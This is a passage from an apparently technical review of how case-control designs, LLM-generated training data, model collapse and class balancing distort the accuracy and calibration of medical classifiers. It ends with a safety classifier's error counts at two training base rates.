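Pavlou and colleagues also cite an analysis of 31 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Studies that did not enrol every eligible patient in turn overestimated accuracy by about 50%. The analysis also estimated that comparing severe cases with healthy controls inflates the diagnostic odds ratio nearly fivefold, but only five of its 487 studies had that design. The confidence interval for this factor ran from 0.6, which would be an underestimate, to 37, so the most extreme design also has the least certain effect. The estimate came from two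 very different tests, one of which showed a much larger effect than the other.

Study design sometimes makes little difference to the results. *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests* pools studies of rapid COVID-19 tests. Its estimates of sensitivity and specificity stayed about the same, at 76.6% and 98.5%, when the analysis left out case-control studies. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* also reports no material change after excluding four of nine studies, although the remaining five left sensitivity uncertain, at anywhere from 59% to 92%. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* evaluates a blood marker of sepsis. The marker's score for distinguishing patients with sepsis from controls was 0.90 out of 1 when some controls were healthy, and 0.85 when all the controls had a similar inflammation without infection.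 The analysis did not test whether chance could explain that difference.

The coronavirus and tuberculosis tests detect part of the microbe itself, which a patient with a different illness doesn't have. This probably explains why their specificity depends so little on who the controls are. CEA and BNP are merely associated with the diseases they are meant to detect, and other conditions raise them too. A classifier that reads messages is more like CEA, since it relies only on the patient's words, and people with panic attacks and people with heart attacks can use the same words.

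### A stomach infection in two countries

Even a test for the microbe itself can miss it when little of it is present. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, studied people with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. They examined tissue samples under a microscope for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and used a more sensitive DNA test to establish who was infected.

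The base rates were similar. The DNA test found the infection in 98.1% of the Portuguese participants and 93.1% of the Mozambicans. But microscopy detected 100 of the 104 Portuguese infections (96.2%) and only 63 of the 95 Mozambican ones (66.3%). The same experienced pathologists examined both sets of samples. Lunet and colleagues think this was probably because the Mozambicans had fewer bacteria. Among infections both tests found, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique and 5.0% in Portugal. The infections microscopy missed were probably milder still.

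This example shows the problem almost in isolation, because the base rates barely differed. It also shows how a change in presentation can distort an estimate of the base rate. The microscope gave a positive result for 63.7% of the Mozambicans. A researcher who divided that by the Portuguese sensitivity, assuming no false positives, would conclude that about 66% of them were infected, but the DNA test found infection in 93%.

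### Bias or a real difference

Lunet and colleagues stress that no flaw in their study's design caused the gap between the two countries. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, make the same point more generally, preferring "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because a test does perform differently in different groups. Kohn and colleagues keep the word "bias", since a study of the sickest patients and the healthiest controls gives the wrong answer for a doctor whose patients are neither. Much of this disagreement is about which question a study should answer, since a figure of 96% is right for the Portuguese shipyard workers in the study but wrong for the outpatients in Maputo.

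*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) calls any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect. It calls the effect a spectrum bias only if the *likelihood ratio* also changes. For a positive result, this ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), so it can stay the same when sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. The correction for base rates multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio that it assumes is constant, so it still works when there is only a spectrum effect but fails when there is a spectrum bias.

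The data come from 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test and a fuller examination to check the result. The table shows the results of the routine readings.

| Setting | Women | Share with lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive smear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 |

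Suppose a researcher had studied only the women at the referral clinic, then corrected for the lower base rate in screening. The prior odds in screening are 70 to 1,250, and multiplying them by 2.3 gives a probability of about 12% that a woman with a positive smear has a lesion. The true figure was about 41%, so evidence from an unsuitable group can make a test look worse than it is, as well as better.

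Some of the difference came from the people reading the smears. When pathologists reread them without knowing the women's histories, and settled disagreements by consensus, specificity was 92% in screening and 77% at the clinic, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 15.

### Moving a test to a population with fewer cases

Usher-Smith and colleagues use simulations to show why accuracy might change with prevalence. In one of their examples, a person has diabetes if their true fasting blood sugar is at least 7 mmol/L. Because of measurement error, the test misclassifies some people, mostly those close to that cutoff. If the whole population's blood sugar is lower, fewer people have diabetes, and more of those who do are only just above the cutoff, so sensitivity falls. Healthy people are further below the cutoff on average, so specificity rises. Over the range of prevalence they simulated, sensitivity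 and specificity each varied by about 30 percentage points, and likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

They also simulated a population with two separate groups, one clearly ill and one clearly well, as in many case-control studies. When 20% of people in each population had the disease, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99% in this one, compared with 85% and 95% in the first kind. Because the base rate was the same, only the number of people near the line could explain the difference.

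In a hypothetical example, a doctor uses the correct base rate of 10% with each of two studies of a test's accuracy. The first study compares 40 hospital patients who have a bacterial throat or ear infection with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. With those figures, a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. The second study, in the general population, reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would make the chance 50%.

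Real studies partly agree with the simulations. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which accuracy changed significantly with prevalence in about a third of cases. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each one-point rise in prevalence, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend. A later comparison of 6,909 studies did find a trend in sensitivity. The odds of catching a true case were 47% higher in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence than in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of clearing a person without the disease were 53% lower. For a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at the lowest prevalence, these differences would change sensitivity to about 85% and specificity to about 81%. Both analyses excluded case-control studies because investigators set the prevalence in those studies.

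These trends are weaker evidence for a spectrum effect than they appear. Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated 10,000 studies under each of several conditions. Accuracy and prevalence were unrelated when the only complication was that the test's accuracy varied between kinds of patient. They were related if a patient characteristic affected both the prevalence and the test, or if the reference test, which is used to establish who has the disease, was sometimes wrong.

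A calculation shows how those mistakes produce a false trend. Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, the reference test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the two tests' errors are unrelated. At a prevalence of 10%, the reference test labels 12.5% of people as ill, but more than a third of them are healthy, so the first test's sensitivity appears to be only 60%. At a prevalence of 50%, nearly everyone labelled as ill is ill, and the apparent sensitivity rises to 81%, although neither the test nor the severity of the disease has changed. A developer who checks a classifier against real messages labelled by a language model could be misled in the same way.

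The direction of the change is also hard to predict. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of 13 tests before and after referral to a specialist. The simulations suggest that sensitivity should be higher after referral, when the disease is usually more advanced. But for all seven signs and symptoms in the study, such as weight loss as a sign of bowel cancer, sensitivity was higher before referral, by a median of 15 points. Most of these differences were individually uncertain, and the other tests followed no common pattern. A hospital therefore can't predict how a classifier's accuracy will change just from knowing that emergencies are rarer in its inbox than in the test set.

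### Generated data as a case-control study

A developer who asks for 5,000 emergencies and 5,000 routine messages has in effect designed a case-control study, because the developer chooses the label first and generates the examples of each class separately. A real inbox is more like what Kohn and colleagues call cross-sectional sampling, in which investigators take everyone with a certain complaint and then find out who has the disease. The healthy people in such a study are the ones a doctor might have suspected of being ill.

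On this view, a generator will tend to fill both groups with easy cases. If asked for "an emergency", it is likely to produce a recognisable one, and if asked for "a routine message", a repeat prescription or a change of appointment. Neither request is likely to produce heartburn that sounds like a heart attack, or the reverse. The earlier finding that GPT-4's "prototypical" cases lean towards the ideal makes this more plausible, though that experiment did not involve the severity of an illness.

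Checking the generated messages can make the problem worse. Developers often discard generated examples when a second model disagrees with the intended label, which removes mistakes but probably also removes messages that two careful readers could label differently. Similarly, two studies of ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg, described by Kohn and colleagues, may have left out unclear scans. They recruited whichever patients were convenient, 146 in total, and found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients, required a yes or no even when the scan was ambiguous, and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%.

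Ransohoff and Feinstein's other fault also has a counterpart in generated data. Doctors use blood tests and scans to establish that a patient had a heart attack, and some of those patients will have written messages beforehand that gave little sign of it. A generator given the label "emergency" writes a message to match, so the text contains evidence for the label. A classifier can then score well by relying on the same signs of an emergency that the generator puts in its messages. This resembles what Kohn and colleagues call incorporation bias, which raises both sensitivity and specificity because the test helps to define who has the disease.

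A developer could instead generate messages about chest discomfort without specifying a label, and decide afterwards which ones are emergencies. This would be closer to cross-sectional sampling and would probably produce more borderline cases. But a person or a model would then have to label the messages from the text alone, and the labels would be least reliable for the borderline cases. Writing the text to fit a label avoids that error but results in a case-control design.

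### What reweighting can supply

Reweighting the classes gives every emergency the same new weight, so it doesn't change the mix of emergencies. If 90% of them were severe before, severe ones still carry 90% of the emergencies' total weight, and the measured sensitivity is still 91%.

A developer who knows that only 30% of real emergencies are severe can use finer weights, dividing each kind's real share by its share in the file. Each severe case then counts as 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3 of a case, and each mild one as 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 cases. This gives the right sensitivity of 67%, provided the generated mild cases resemble real ones, but the result depends heavily on a few messages. A file with 4,500 severe and 500 mild emergencies, weighted this way, is only about as informative as 1,000 emergencies in the right mix. If the file contains no mild emergencies, the required weight is 0.7 / 0, which is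 undefined, and there are no mild cases to apply it to.

Supporters of correction can reply that developers should specify the severity of each case in the prompt, as the developers of the caesarean system did. This helps if the generator can write a convincing mild emergency, and it is much cheaper than collecting real ones. But the developer still needs to know how common mild emergencies are and what patients say in them. An instruction to make an emergency "mild" may produce a textbook case with less pain.

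Most of this argument is an analogy, because the effects measured in this section come from real patients, and mostly from laboratory tests, scans or physical signs. The closest link to AI is a warning Pavlou and colleagues cite, that testing diagnostic software on separate groups of ill and healthy people can inflate its measured performance, but this also concerns real patients. The comparisons of generated with real patients described earlier show that generators choose unrepresentative patients. They covered age, sex, race and reasons for seeing a doctor, but not the severity of cases or the number of look-alikes, so they don't show how closely a generated set resembles a study of the sickest and the healthiest. The finding that language models have trouble matching real patients' tone and style is more direct evidence, but it rests on the judgement of the team that built one set of messages.

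Kohn and colleagues add that even a flawed study can be informative if its bias has a known direction. If a test gives many false positives among healthy medical students, it will do at least as badly among patients with similar diseases. By the same reasoning, a classifier that misses many textbook emergencies is unlikely to do better with subtle ones. A hospital could reject that classifier without collecting any real messages, although a high score on the same set would be much less informative.

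## The view that enough real data limits the distortion

Supporters of the fourth view argue that a developer doesn't need a perfect generator as long as enough real data stays in the training set. Real messages can supply the mild emergencies that a generator never wrote, which reweighting cannot do. Most of the evidence for this view comes from a dispute about model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

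The dispute involves two errors. A limited sample can miss rare cases by chance. The generator can also produce some cases too often and others too rarely, which makes the dataset's proportions wrong from the start. Real data is a good remedy for missing cases but a much weaker one for wrong proportions.

### How a rare finding disappears

If a finding appears in 0.1% of X-ray reports, a random sample of 1,000 reports has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no example of it. A model that learns only the frequencies in a sample without the finding will never write it. If the next model is trained only on that model's output, it will never write the finding either.

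A finding that survives the first sample can still disappear later. If each model copies the frequencies in its 1,000 reports exactly and writes 1,000 new ones, the chance that the finding has disappeared is 53% by the second set, 63% by the third and 84% by the tenth. The models are unbiased, so across many such chains of models the finding still makes up an average of 0.1% of reports in the tenth set. In the few chains where it survives, it is on average about six times too common. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) describes the same pattern in a statistical model of language, where the expected distribution stays correct but random variation between samples eventually causes collapse.

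Larger samples greatly reduce this risk. With 10,000 reports, the chance of missing the finding in the first sample is about 1 in 22,000. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of rounds before a model forgets a word grows roughly in line with how often the word occurred in the original text.

A larger sample doesn't correct a wrong base rate. If a generator makes half its messages emergencies, about half of any sample will be emergencies, whatever its size.

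### Replacing real data or adding to it

The best-known warning came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. An earlier version of their work distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tails of the data distribution, from late collapse, in which it merges different kinds of cases and no longer resembles the original data. Alemohammad and others reached a similar conclusion with image generators. They compared training on generated images alone, with a fixed set of real images, and with fresh real images in every round. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the fresh images prevented the models from getting worse.

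Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that many of these experiments discarded the earlier data after each round, whereas developers usually keep it. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories when the new stories replaced the old ones, but later models did as well as the first or better when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

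The accumulated datasets were also larger, so the team ran another test in which datasets containing only generated data grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Size alone therefore didn't explain the benefit of keeping the old data.

The mathematical argument uses a chain of linear models, each fitted to noisy output from earlier ones. If new data replaces old data, every round adds the same amount of error. If the new set replaces the old one but grows each round, round i adds about 1/i of that amount. If all the data accumulates, round i adds at most about 1/i² of it, and these fractions never sum to more than π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the approximate total error, with the first model's error set to 1.

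| Rounds | Data replaced | Data replaced by ever larger sets | All data kept (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The errors in this proof come from random noise, and none of the models consistently overproduces one kind of case. The proof therefore shows that keeping old data controls random errors, but it doesn't cover a generator that always writes too many emergencies.

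A model can also lose some rare cases even when its average error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with an image model trained on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the model still produced both men and women after several rounds, but it apparently no longer produced glasses or accessories. Its error also rose slowly, unlike that of the language models.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the dispute is partly about what "model collapse" means. They found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one of Alemohammad's experiments, a standard measure of the difference between real and generated images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because the images had become worse, while Gerstgrasser's team said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped growing.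 Schaeffer, who worked on both replies, considers the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic because they generally assume that developers discard all their real data. But *Position* treats the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

For rare cases, it also matters whether the real data is old or new. Keeping the original 1,000 reports preserves any rare finding they contain. If they lack the finding, as they would 37% of the time, keeping them won't supply it, but new reports can.

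### A small generated share and a lasting error

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, answered that adding real data doesn't solve the problem if the generated data is systematically wrong. They studied a single round of training on a mixture and found that even 1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. In the simplest version of their theory, with plenty of data, the error on real cases is approximately

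error ≈ σ² × (d/n) + p² × c².

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of features the model uses, σ² is the random noise in the labels, p is the share of the data that is generated, and c² measures how far the rule behind the generated labels differs from the real one. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not.

The formula also shows that a small generated share can do little damage. If σ² and c² are both 1, a generated share of 1% leaves a permanent error of 0.0001, which equals the first term only at 10,000 examples per feature. A share of 10% leaves an error of 0.01, which equals the first term at just 100 examples per feature. The "1%" result therefore mainly concerns developers with very large datasets, and a hospital with a few thousand messages would reach other limits first.

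Experiments with handwritten digits agreed with the theory. In tests with small language models, moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from more data but did not stop it. Dohmatob and colleagues expected a complete halt at larger scales.

Dohmatob and colleagues reach a result compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. They define synthetic data as data whose distribution differs from the real one, so their proof includes a bias that Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof leaves out. Accumulating data can keep the error from growing without removing it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

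The same reasoning applies to a base rate. If a share α of the training set is generated, then

base rate of the mixture = (1 − α) × real rate + α × generated rate.

If 1% of real messages and 50% of generated ones describe emergencies, a training set that is one tenth generated has a base rate of 5.9%, almost six times the real rate. A hospital with 10,000 generated messages would need 480,000 real ones to bring the rate down to 2%. Those would include 4,800 real emergencies, so the hospital would hardly need the generator. Correcting the odds with a formula is much easier than collecting that many real messages.

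*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) extends this to repeated training with fresh real data in each round. In its equation, the expected error in the next training set is the share of generated data multiplied by the sum of the previous model's bias and the effect of any noise added to its output. Halving that share halves the error passed on, but eliminating the error requires using no generated data.

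They also show that the count for a category can stay correct while the pictures in it change. In an experiment with pictures of clothing, they added noise to the generated pictures before each new round of training. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had made real-looking bags less common and caused the classifier to label some other pictures as bags.

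### Where the dispute stands

Three papers from 2026 agree that model collapse depends on the conditions of training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated data, and that keeping enough real data reduces it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds two other conditions from earlier research, the quality of the first model and the growth of the training set. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) even describes a model that trains entirely on generated data without collapsing, because its generator learns only from stable sources.

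The remaining disagreement is about how to use generated data that is somewhat wrong. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms that training a linear model on a mixture of real and generated data leaves a permanent error, but shows that a simple two-stage procedure avoids it. Mixing may therefore not be the best way to combine the two.

The kind of generated text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared two kinds in large-scale training. Real text rephrased by a model often helped, but textbook-style passages written from scratch by a model often made the trained model worse, even when most of the training data was natural. Part of the reason is probably that a rephrased document keeps much of its original subject matter, while the generator determines what a textbook passage covers. This suggests that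 a hospital would do better to have a model reword real messages than invent new ones.

### Medical records written by successive models

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what could happen if hospitals trained models on records that earlier models had written. They trained a model on real records and had it write a new set. They then returned to the starting model, which had not been trained on medicine, and trained it only on the generated set, repeating this for four rounds. Because they restarted from the same model each time, any decline had to come from the data and not from damage carried over from the previous round of training.

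In one experiment they used 790 clinical notes from several medical specialties. The number of different medical terms fell in every round.

| Text | Different medical terms | Perplexity of the model on real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 17 |
| Round 1 | 464 | 81 |
| Round 2 | 379 | 214 |
| Round 3 | 303 | 440 |
| Round 4 | 222 | 787 |

The total loss was 66%, and almost half of it came in the first round. That first-round loss is the most relevant result for a developer who generates a dataset only once. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose 45-fold on real notes, while the models' confidence on generated notes increased. A team that tested only on generated notes would have thought its models were improving.

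In a larger experiment with 216,307 radiology reports, mentions of masses, nodules and fractures fell to 0% of the reports examined after four rounds, while mentions of pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts remained. Chance is a poor explanation for losing these findings in four rounds, because even a finding in only 0.1% of that many reports would appear about 200 times.

The settings used to generate the reports are a better explanation. The models in the study by He and colleagues ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words likelier, and could choose only from the 50 likeliest words at each step. That temperature raises the odds of one word over another to the power 1/0.7. If a word should be chosen over a single alternative 1% of the time, it is chosen about 0.14% of the time after one round, less than 0.01% after two, and about five times in a billion after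 four, even if every model learns its training data perfectly. These common settings therefore bias the generator against rare cases, and a larger sample cannot correct that bias.

The team also trained a model to write reports from 9,781 chest X-rays. Every round used the real images, and only the training reports were generated. By the fourth round, 0.9% of the model's reports were unique, down from 96.2%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a life-threatening condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Detection of fluid around the lungs fell from 83% to almost zero. The real X-rays did not prevent this decline, because training rewarded the model for reproducing reports that did not reflect what the images showed.

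Some of these figures conflict. He and colleagues report that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%. They also report that the last model found a collapsed lung in 95% of all images and that it classed 95% of images as normal. They give the fall in their composite safety score as 55% in one place and 70% in another. The other measures support the general decline well, but the exact rates are less reliable.

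The decline also showed when two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were acceptable, without knowing which round each came from. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65% from the next model, and about 88% from the last two. Since 57% is already high, the starting model was weak.

Counting the number of different words did not always reveal the damage. In a test with notes on glaucoma patients, that number rose from 11,195 to 37,456, but much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant to medicine, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common.

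### Which remedies worked

He and colleagues then compared three remedies, training a small language model on radiology reports for four rounds with each one. They mixed in real reports, generated more reports, or filtered the data for quality. Each round used 5,000 training reports unless the table shows a different number.

| Training data | Perplexity on real reports after four rounds |
|---|---|
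| Generated only | 211.5 |
| Generated only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.19 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.09 |
| 50% real | 6.81 |
| 75% real | 6.21 |

The model trained on the original reports had a perplexity of about 5.4, so replacing a quarter of the generated reports with real ones prevented nearly all the damage on this measure. Generating more reports did not help. He and colleagues conclude that it made matters worse, but the results without real data varied so much that the difference between 211.5 and 346.6 may be noise. Even so, a fivefold increase in data should have helped considerably if the models were losing rare words only by chance.

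The models' own writing recovered much less than their ability to predict real reports. With 25% real data, the model's output contained only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 it used with no real data. Filtering raised this to 93, but the original reports had several thousand. A quarter real data could be enough for a developer who wants a model to recognise real text, but not for one who wants to generate the next dataset.

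The filter removed the quarter of generated reports that least resembled real ones. It also favoured the real reports furthest from the average, to keep unusual cases. Otherwise it could easily have removed the rare findings it was meant to protect. He and colleagues found the most consistent protection with 75% real data and suggest that at least 50% to 75% may be necessary, though they expect the threshold to vary.

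Real data limits the bias from the temperature setting but doesn't remove it. In the two-way choice above, the rare word eventually disappears if all the training data is generated. If half the data in each round is real, the word's share settles at about 0.53%, compared with the correct 1%. With 75% real data, it settles at about 0.77%.

The percentage of real data is also a poor guide to whether it includes a rare case. If a quarter of 5,000 reports are real, there is a 29% chance that none of those 1,250 contains a finding that occurs in 0.1% of reports. If three quarters are real, the chance is 2%. A hospital would need about 3,000 real reports for a 95% chance of having at least one example, whatever their share of the training set.

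The study's findings may not fully apply to current practice, partly because its models were small or old. For text, it tested the remedies only on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and the largest models in the study had 8 billion. A stronger model would probably write better reports in the first round and lose less in each later round, although the glaucoma notes, which came from one of the larger models, also deteriorated. More importantly, the main experiments used no real records after the first round, whereas hospitals keep their old records and doctors still write or correct many of the new ones. He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may be more gradual in practice. Their main results are best read as a worst case, and their results with mixed datasets are closer to what a hospital would face.

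In another experiment, which did resemble ordinary use, they trained classifiers on 1,000 real X-rays, with or without 4,000 generated ones, and tested them on real X-rays. The generated images brought no consistent improvement. Some conditions became slightly easier to detect and others harder.

### Filtering against an incomplete set of real cases

Real data can also serve as a reference for deciding which generated cases to keep, but only if it covers the cases that matter. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that a narrow reference can speed up the loss of variety. For example, a heart clinic that kept only the generated messages most like its real ones would throw out accurate descriptions of strokes, and every later model would be trained on fewer of them.

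Their theory starts from the finding that accumulated data preserves variety. For a simple bell curve with 100 new examples per round, the expected variance settles at about 98% of its original value. But if a filter keeps only the examples closest to a fixed target, the variance falls towards zero, even though all the selected data accumulates. Variance falls fastest in the early rounds.

Qiao and colleagues tested this with image generators over ten rounds. In each round they produced four times as many images as they needed and used a filter to keep a quarter. In one test, the filter's reference contained only aeroplanes, and the other nine classes in the original data quickly became less common. In another, each of ten parties held a different, uneven part of the real data. The table gives results for the same ten classes when the filter used such an uneven reference. *Recall* measures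 how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover, from 0 to 1.

| Method of selection | Distance from real images (lower is better) | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 |
| Closest to the centre of the reference | 116 | 0.35 |
| Matching the reference's spread | 115 | 0.47 |
| Closest to the centres of clusters | 102 | 0.40 |
| Combined scores from all ten parties | 71 | 0.58 |

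All three filters with a single reference covered less variety than random selection, and two of them also produced less realistic images overall. With photographs of faces, however, the same filters did better than random selection on both measures, probably because faces resemble each other enough for even a biased sample to be a useful guide.

Qiao and colleagues used the original images to train the first generator and as references, but did not train later models on them. Their experiments therefore don't show that training on real data fails to limit the distortion. A hospital that filtered generated messages and also trained on its real ones would have some protection against the narrowing.

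The combined method lets several institutions score generated cases against a shared summary of their data without exchanging records. It improved results because some of the ten parties held cases that others lacked. It would not help with a condition that none of them had recorded, because nothing in the summary would lead the filter to keep generated cases of that condition.

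## Do trained models keep the proportions of their training data?

A generator's wrong base rate does harm only if the trained model adopts it, and even then a developer may be able to correct it. Suppose a share π of real cases are positive, and a developer trains a model on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. By the correction formula described earlier, a model that fully adopts the 50% base rate will overstate the odds of a positive case by a factor of (1 − π)/π, which is 99 for a condition that affects 1% of people. Experiments can check this prediction.

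Many developers have unintentionally tested whether models keep the proportions of their training data, because they balance that data before training. If 1% of patients are ill, a model can be right 99% of the time by calling every patient healthy, and balancing the data is a common way to discourage this.

### Balancing real medical records

There are several ways to balance a dataset. Undersampling discards cases from the larger class, and oversampling duplicates cases from the smaller one. SMOTE, a very simple generator from 2002, takes a real case from the smaller class, finds similar ones, and creates a new case at a random point on the line between the original and one of the similar cases.

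*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compared all three methods with leaving the data alone, in simulations of medical risk models. The models used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate the odds. The paper reports errors as logarithms, which are converted to factors here. When 1% of cases were positive, balancing typically made the estimated odds at least 90 times too high, close to the predicted 99. At 10% the odds were at least 8 times too high (9 was predicted), and at 30% they were at least twice the correct value (2.3 times was predicted). Without balancing, they were within about 5% of the correct value. These models therefore copied the base rate almost completely.

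The copied proportions were also easy to correct. Multiplying all the predicted odds by one constant, chosen on the original data, usually brought them within about 7% of the correct value. But models trained with SMOTE also tended to give estimates that were too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a single constant can't correct both.

The team also built models to detect ovarian cancer from the records of 3,369 women, about a fifth of whom had a malignant tumour. The balanced models were no better than the others at ranking patients by risk. They caught far more cancers at the usual cutoff of 50%, but lowering the cutoff on an ordinary model had much the same effect. The balanced models also overestimated risk, which could do harm. If doctors used one to refer every woman with an estimated risk above 30% to a specialist centre, the result would be worse than referring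 nobody, by a standard measure that weighs cancers found against unnecessary referrals.

### Flexible models copy less

Logistic regression has a single constant term that can absorb a change in the base rate, so it may copy the proportions of its training data unusually well. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with eight kinds of model on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing did not systematically improve ranking, and it generally made the probabilities less accurate. The table converts the paper's calibration results for four tasks into the factor by which the odds were wrong. Before balancing, that factor was at most about 1.2 for these four models.

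| Task and model | Real share of cases | Predicted factor | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | 24 | 31 | 26 | 6.1 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | 21 | 24 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

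Undersampling changed the odds by roughly the predicted factor in all four tasks. Among the other datasets, the clearest exception is a task about weeks with low blood sugar, where the odds were 2.8 times too high rather than the predicted 9.4 times. The stated share of positive cases, 9.6%, is probably wrong for that test set, because the unbalanced model's squared error (0.138) is larger than the error from assigning everyone a 9.6% risk (0.087).

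Duplicated and invented cases had much less effect on some of the flexible models, probably because such models can learn the added cases individually. A decision tree that keeps splitting until each branch contains only one class gives much the same answer whether a case appears once or twenty times. The copies mainly affect predictions for patients who closely resemble the copied case, and few new patients do.

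The same could happen with text from a language model. If generated emergencies have a recognisable style, a flexible classifier trained on generated and real messages could associate the inflated rate of emergencies with that style, and treat real messages much as it would have without the generated ones. Its probabilities for real messages would then need less correction than the label counts suggest. It would also have learned little about real emergencies from the generated ones.

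The correction formula works only if the model has fully adopted the base rate of its training data. In the intensive care example, SMOTE made the odds 1.4 times too high, so dividing them by 21, as the formula requires, would leave them about 14 times too low.

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the formula on boosted trees trained with SMOTE on five public datasets. Liu measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the outcomes actually occur, on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying the formula raised the average error from 0.090 to 0.096. On a dataset of census records, the error more than doubled, from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu then used real cases held back from training to learn a new mapping from the model's scores to probabilities, which reduced the average error to 0.026.

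Liu suspects that the formula failed because SMOTE changes how the smaller class is presented as well as its size. Results from Andersen and colleagues suggest that the models may also have shifted too little toward the new base rate. Liu's figures fit the second explanation, since SMOTE raised the average calibration error only slightly, from 0.052 to 0.061. Both explanations could be right, and recalibrating on real cases helps with either.

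*Tipping the Balance* summarises simulations by Carriero and others in which balanced models overestimated risk and standard recalibration did not fully correct them. The evidence against routine balancing is fairly consistent. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, cites a 2024 comparison of 1,566 prediction models in which undersampling and oversampling generally inflated risk estimates without improving ranking. Liu is more favourable to SMOTE than the medical teams are, because SMOTE slightly improved ranking on the five public datasets.

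### A safety classifier at two base rates

Chatbot developers often place a second model in front of the chatbot to block unsafe requests. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) built one for Taiwan by fine-tuning Meta's Llama Guard 3 on local prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe. A language model produced about half of the unsafe prompts by rewriting harmless ones, and people checked the results. The team also trained two versions on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, one with the generated prompts and one without. They tested all three versions on the same 665 prompts, 20% of which were unsafe. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

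| Training data | Training prompts | Unsafe prompts missed (of 133) | Safe prompts blocked (of 532) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe | 16,267 | 8 | 1 |
| 50% unsafe | 2,336 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% unsafe, no generated prompts | 1,078 | 3 | 9 |

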